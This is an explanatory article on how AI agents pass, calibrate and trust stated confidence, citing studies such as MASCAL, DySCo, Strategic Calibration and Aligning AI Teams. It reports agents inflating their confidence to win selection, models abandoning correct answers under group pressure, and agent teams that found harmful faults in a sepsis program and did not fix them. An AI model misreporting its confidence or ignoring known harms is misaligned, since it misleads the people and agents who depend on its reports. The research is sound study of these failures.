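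Seeing its earlier answer may matter more for an agent than for a model in a chat, because the software around a long-running agent often shortens or summarises its history to save space. If that removes the agent's earlier conclusion but leaves a reviewer's objection, the agent is in much the same position as Gemma with its answer hidden. The researchers did not test this, but it would be simple to check.

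Researchers disagree about why models yield to group pressure. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) largely blames preference training, which it says penalises dissent in the effort to make models helpful and harmless. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) disputes that this is the only cause, and traces the effect of group pressure on factual answers to the middle layers of the network. If models that have only been pretrained also yield, changing the reward model won't be enough to prevent it.

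Models take some account of how accurate an adviser is. With its own answer hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time when its confidence was below 77% and the adviser was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on a two-option question. That threshold rose to 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and to 96% for one with 70%. The thresholds correctly rose with the adviser's accuracy, but they were far too high. An agent should switch only when the adviser is more likely to be right than it is, so they should have been 50%, 60% and 70%.

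## When one agent should rely on another's stated confidence

In the latitude experiment, the researchers told Gemma how accurate its adviser was, but deployed agents rarely get that information. For example, when one coding agent hands another a patch with a short explanation and perhaps the words "90% sure", the second agent has to decide whether to build on the patch or check it first.

An agent's stated confidence is a form of testimony, because the receiver can't see how the sender arrived at it and has to judge the source. Relying on it is reasonable if the sender says "90%" much more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and if the receiver knows how often the sender's past claims at 90% proved correct. The sender must also gain nothing by inflating the number, and the number must reach the receiver intact, with a clear record of which claim it refers to.

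### What "90% sure" is worth

Suppose 30% of a coding agent's fixes work. The agent says "90% sure" about 80% of the fixes that work and 70% of those that fail. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a fix works once the agent has said this is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.7}=\frac{0.24}{0.73}\approx0.33.$$

The agent's report raises the estimated chance of success from 30% to 33%. The increase comes from how much more often the agent says this about good fixes than about bad ones. The calculation doesn't use the number 90, so any other word said in the same cases would have the same effect. The table varies the ratio between good and bad fixes in how often the agent says it, and keeps the success rate at 30%.

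| Says "90% sure" on working fixes | Says it on failed fixes | Chance of success after "90% sure" | Chance after any other report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 33% | 22% |
| 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 80% | 4% | 90% | 8% |

The receiver can use a record of past results to correct the scale. In the first row, it would treat "90% sure" as 33% and anything else as 22%. Those figures are perfectly calibrated, but the correction leaves the AUROC at 0.55. The first row is realistic, because the coding models that reviewed finished patches had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58.

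The record also has to come from similar work. Suppose the same agent moves to easier bugs, where 80% of its fixes work, and its habits in stating confidence stay the same. Fixes it labels "90% sure" will now work 82% of the time, and a receiver that still expects 33% will waste a lot of effort on checks.

Whether to check also depends on how much time a check takes and how much an unnoticed fault wastes. Suppose a check takes an hour and always finds a fault, while an unnoticed fault wastes four hours. Skipping the check then saves time on average only if the chance of success is above 75%. In the first row, the receiver should check every fix, however confident the sender says it is. In the second, it can skip 31 checks per 100 fixes, but seven faults get through and waste 28 hours, so the net saving is three hours. In the third, it saves 27 hours of checking and loses about 11 to faults.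 Stated confidence has to separate good work from bad very well before it saves much checking.

### Training the sender and the receiver

In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) present MASCAL, a method from October that trains both the agent that passes on an answer and the agent that receives it. In its main test, an upstream agent searches for the answer to one part of a question and passes on its answer, evidence and confidence. A downstream agent can search further before it answers the whole question. All the agents start as copies of Qwen3 8B.

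Each agent writes its answer, then a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, then a marker for high or low confidence. Its confidence comes from the scores $z_H$ and $z_L$ that the network gives the two markers:

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H - z_L)}}$$

Equal scores give a confidence of 50%. Training can adjust this number directly, so the model doesn't first have to write a percentage it rarely uses. A right-or-wrong reward trains the reasoning and the answer, a reward based on the Brier score trains the analysis, and a logarithmic penalty trains the number.

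The researchers train the upstream agent on half of the questions, freeze it, and have it write reports on the other half. The downstream agent trains on those reports, including their mistakes, so it can learn how often this particular upstream agent is right when it states 70% confidence.

To strengthen that learning, they hide the incoming confidence and recompute the probability of every token the downstream agent wrote. If the log-probability of token $t$ changes by $\Delta_t$, the token's weight in the right-or-wrong training becomes

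$$w_t = 1 + 0.5\,(s_t - \bar{s}), \qquad s_t = \tanh|\Delta_t|,$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of $s_t$ over the response. Suppose seeing a low confidence raises the probability of starting another search from 20% to 60%. Then $s_t$ is 0.8, and with an average of 0.1 the token gets a weight of 1.35. A token that the number didn't affect gets 0.95.

Each column of the table shows accuracy averaged over three sets of questions. In the second column, two upstream agents report on the same part of the question. In the last two columns, the downstream agent reviews a complete answer.

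| | Search, one report | Search, two reports | Logic, review | Mathematics, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, right-or-wrong reward | 50.5% | 50.5% | 71.5% | 72.8% |
| Team, right-or-wrong reward, no confidence passed | 47.5% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| Best of four other team methods | 49.8% | 56.3% | 69.5% | 71.9% |
| MASCAL | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |

With one report and no stated confidence, the team did worse than a single agent. Two of the four other methods also pass confidence between agents, but neither performed nearly as well as MASCAL. The upstream agent's confidence was informative, with an AUROC of 0.87 on the main search questions, and the downstream agent searched more when that confidence was low.

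Fan and colleagues then hid the number in the finished system or replaced it with random values. With one report, hiding it lowered search accuracy from 59.0% to 50.0%, and random values lowered it to 49.3%. On mathematics, hiding the number lowered accuracy by only about a point, probably because a reviewer can judge a solution by reading it. Random values lowered it by almost six points, so a false number can do more harm than no number.

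The nine-point drop on search overstates how much the stated confidence helps, because the downstream agent had learned to depend on it. Some of MASCAL's gain also seems to come from calibration training itself. When the researchers trained the downstream agent without the logarithmic penalty, accuracy fell to 52.4% with one report and 51.8% with two, below the 54.8% of the team that passed no confidence. They conclude that an uncalibrated signal can mislead more than a missing one. The result with random values supports that conclusion, but this comparison doesn't, because it changed only the downstream agent's training and not the signal it received.

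MASCAL's stated confidence still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones in chains longer than any in its training. On questions that needed four steps, it got 20.2% right, with an AUROC of 0.76. Its Brier score was 0.174, slightly worse than the 0.161 it would have earned by stating 20.2% every time. Its confidence levels no longer matched how often it was right, but another agent could correct them using a record of past results.

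Knowing which answers are doubtful doesn't make them easy to fix. The most confident fifth of MASCAL's answers were right 86% to 97% of the time, depending on the task. But rerunning the same search process on the least confident fifth raised overall accuracy by only about 0.7 points.

### Trust without training

MASCAL's receiver has seen thousands of reports from a single sender. Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, describe a June scheme called DySCo that needs no such training. Before each round of discussion, it scores how useful a message from agent $j$ would be to agent $i$. With the default weights, the score is

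$$s_{ij} = 0.30\,T_j + 0.20\,c_j + 0.25\,D_{ij} + 0.15\,H_{ij} - 0.10\,L_j,$$

where $T_j$ is the sender's trust score, $c_j$ its stated confidence, $D_{ij}$ how far the two agents disagree, $H_{ij}$ how relevant the sender's role is, and $L_j$ the length of the message. Each agent hears only from the two highest-scoring senders. On multiple-choice questions, $D_{ij}$ is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match, so a disagreement adds more to the score than going from 0% to 100% confidence.

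Six agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, solved 84.3% of grade-school mathematics problems this way. In a debate where every agent heard every other, they solved 82.0% and used about three times as much text. Accuracy fell to 81.5% without the trust scores and 82.1% without the disagreement term. Gou and Liu don't report a version without stated confidence, but raising its weight from 0.20 to 0.35 slightly lowered average accuracy, from 82.7% to 82.3%.

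The trust scores also rest on much less evidence than a record of past results would provide. In the published algorithm, all agents start each question with equal trust, and their scores change over at most three rounds. An agent's score rises when a checker approves its reasoning, but also when it agrees with the majority, so it can gain trust by repeating a popular myth. Gou and Liu warn that stated confidence may amplify overconfident errors and that agents that do well early may crowd out the rest. Checking answers with a tool such as a test suite would make the trust scores much more meaningful.

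### When a high number wins the job

MASCAL rewards its upstream agent for accurate confidence and gives it no reward for being believed. In other systems, agents compete on stated confidence, because a coordinator collects their candidate answers and passes on only the ones with the highest confidence.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested how competing for selection changes the confidence agents state. Six agents, built on Qwen and DeepSeek models, competed for two places on each of 200 web-search queries. The researchers kept each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked for its confidence again under different stated payoffs. When the payoff depended only on being selected, average confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral request, and 96% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection.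 When the payoff also included a Brier-based score, average confidence rose by only 0.070, but 52% still crossed the cutoff.

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy only if the score is the whole payoff. Overstating confidence by $d$ costs $\eta d^2$, where $\eta$ is the weight on the score, while crossing the cutoff brings the full benefit $b$ at once. Exaggeration therefore pays whenever

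$$b > \eta d^2.$$

If an agent's honest estimate is 60% and it must state 66% to win, then with $\eta = 1$ the penalty for lying is 0.0036. A larger $\eta$ deters agents whose honest estimates are further from the cutoff, but there can always be one close enough to gain by lying.

The paper's remedy, Audited Pivot Scoring, changes the payoff in three ways:

1. The platform deducts whatever selection is worth to the agent.
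2. It charges the agent for the value that the other agents lose when it takes a place.
3. It audits randomly chosen candidates, including ones it didn't select. It pays for verified success in a selected place and adds a Brier-based score for the stated confidence. Rarer audits bring larger payments, so the average stays the same.

Suppose an agent and a rival compete for one place, which is worth one point if the winner succeeds. The rival reports 65%, and the agent's honest estimate is 60%. If the agent claims 70%, it wins the place, has 0.65 points deducted and expects to gain 0.60 from success. It therefore expects to lose 0.05 points, plus another 0.01 on the Brier score. If its honest estimate were 70%, it would expect to gain 0.05 points from the same claim. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an agent's honest estimate is always its single best report.

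The most fragile assumption is that the platform knows exactly what selection is worth. When the platform's figure was off by 5%, the mechanism's selections matched those from honest reports on only 46.5% of queries. A simpler rule, which deducts the benefit and pays the score but has no charge or payment for success, matched on about 15%. The proof also assumes that agents care only about their average payoff in the current round. With a 10% audit rate and six candidates, more than half of the rounds have no audit, and payments vary 15 to 30 times as much as with full auditing. The proof does not cover collusion, benefits from outside the platform, or agents that tailor the answer itself to win.

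Language models also had trouble following the incentives. When they had a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report, their confidence differed from the honest estimate by an average of 0.014 under the new mechanism and 0.007 under the simpler rule. The simpler rule also matched the honest selection more often, on 92.5% of queries compared with 85.5%. Audited scoring did better when the payoff calculations were noisy, because it more heavily penalizes lies that change the selection.

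An agent's stated confidence may be inaccurate even when it is perfectly honest. The agents' frozen estimates had a Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Discussion among the agents improved their calibration, lowering the score to 0.198, but the search results selected using the new estimates got worse, falling from 0.453 to 0.364 on a standard measure of ranking quality.

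If a company owns all its agents, it can avoid rewarding them for having their answers selected, which is easier than using audits and charges. It would have to do this in training too, because reinforcement learning that rewards an agent whenever the team uses its answer could teach it to inflate its confidence, even if no prompt mentions a payoff.

### Whether the number survives the handoff

Agents from different companies need a shared message format, and one of the best known is Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, or A2A. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the project in August 2026, version 1.0 became final in March. Neither messages nor tasks in A2A have a field for confidence, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. A message has an identifier, the sender's role, content, and optional metadata and extensions, and a task has a status, a history and outputs.

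A task's status can be "completed", which Google Cloud defines as having finished successfully, or "failed", which means it ended with an error. An agent that is 55% sure of its fix and one that is 99% sure would both normally report "completed". If coding agents wrongly believe that most of their failed patches work, they will report many of those patches as "completed".

Developers can add a confidence field themselves. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) explains how an agent can declare custom features in its "Agent Card", the file that describes it to other agents. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists four official examples, none of them named for confidence: Secure Passport, Timestamp, Traceability and Agent Gateway Protocol. A developer could also put "confidence: 0.9" in the free-form metadata, but *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) warns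 that different agents may interpret this field differently. The 0.9 could be the chance that the tests pass, the chance that the bug is gone, or a similarity score from a search engine.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools and data, the annotations in *mcp types* include a "priority" between 0 and 1. According to the Go project's version of the code, this number measures importance, with 1 for data that is effectively required, but an agent could easily mistake it for a probability. A useful confidence field would need to specify what event the number refers to and how the sender produced it, and ideally link to the sender's past results.

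### A team in which nobody checks the whole

Stated confidence can also mislead because each agent vouches only for its own part. If agents report 95% confidence in each of eight parts of a program, and the reports are perfectly calibrated and the parts fail independently, all eight parts will work only 66% of the time.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. Each had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose a balance. With Claude Mythos Preview, programs built by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than programs built by single agents.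 The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

Agents in teams tested the assembled program less often than single agents did, found harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average. Controlling for whether any agent had tested the whole program reduced the gap to 18 points, adding whether any had discovered harm reduced it to 17, and adding whether any had attempted a fix reduced it to 4. Reduced checking therefore explains only part of the gap, and the failure to act on a discovered fault seems to matter more. The exact share attributed to each factor depends on the order in which the factors are added, and the analysis relies on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts.

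Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when their instructions mentioned safety. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one coder responsible for the whole program, with permission to change any file, which brought the teams back to the level of single agents. On a second task, a news recommender, the gap was 3 to 17 points, and less checking and fixing consistently explained part of it for only one model. The study used only Claude models and didn't have the agents exchange confidence figures. Still, it suggests that when eight agents each report success, someone has to be responsible for checking whether the whole program works.

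### The person who reads the final report

The last reader in a chain of agents is often a person who sees only text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked participants to read a model's answer and explanation and estimate the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.6. They also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

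The overestimate is probably larger than in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. The choice of questions doesn't explain the loss of discrimination as easily, since the models had useful information about which answers to doubt and little of it reached the reader.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. An agent's final report may run to several pages, so its length alone could make the work seem more reliable. People did respond to plain statements of doubt. They were least confident after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure".

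Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing ratings, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a model that always worded its answers this way.

Participants made better estimates when the wording matched the model's confidence, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell that some of the model's answers were doubtful, but most participants didn't know the subject well enough to find better ones.
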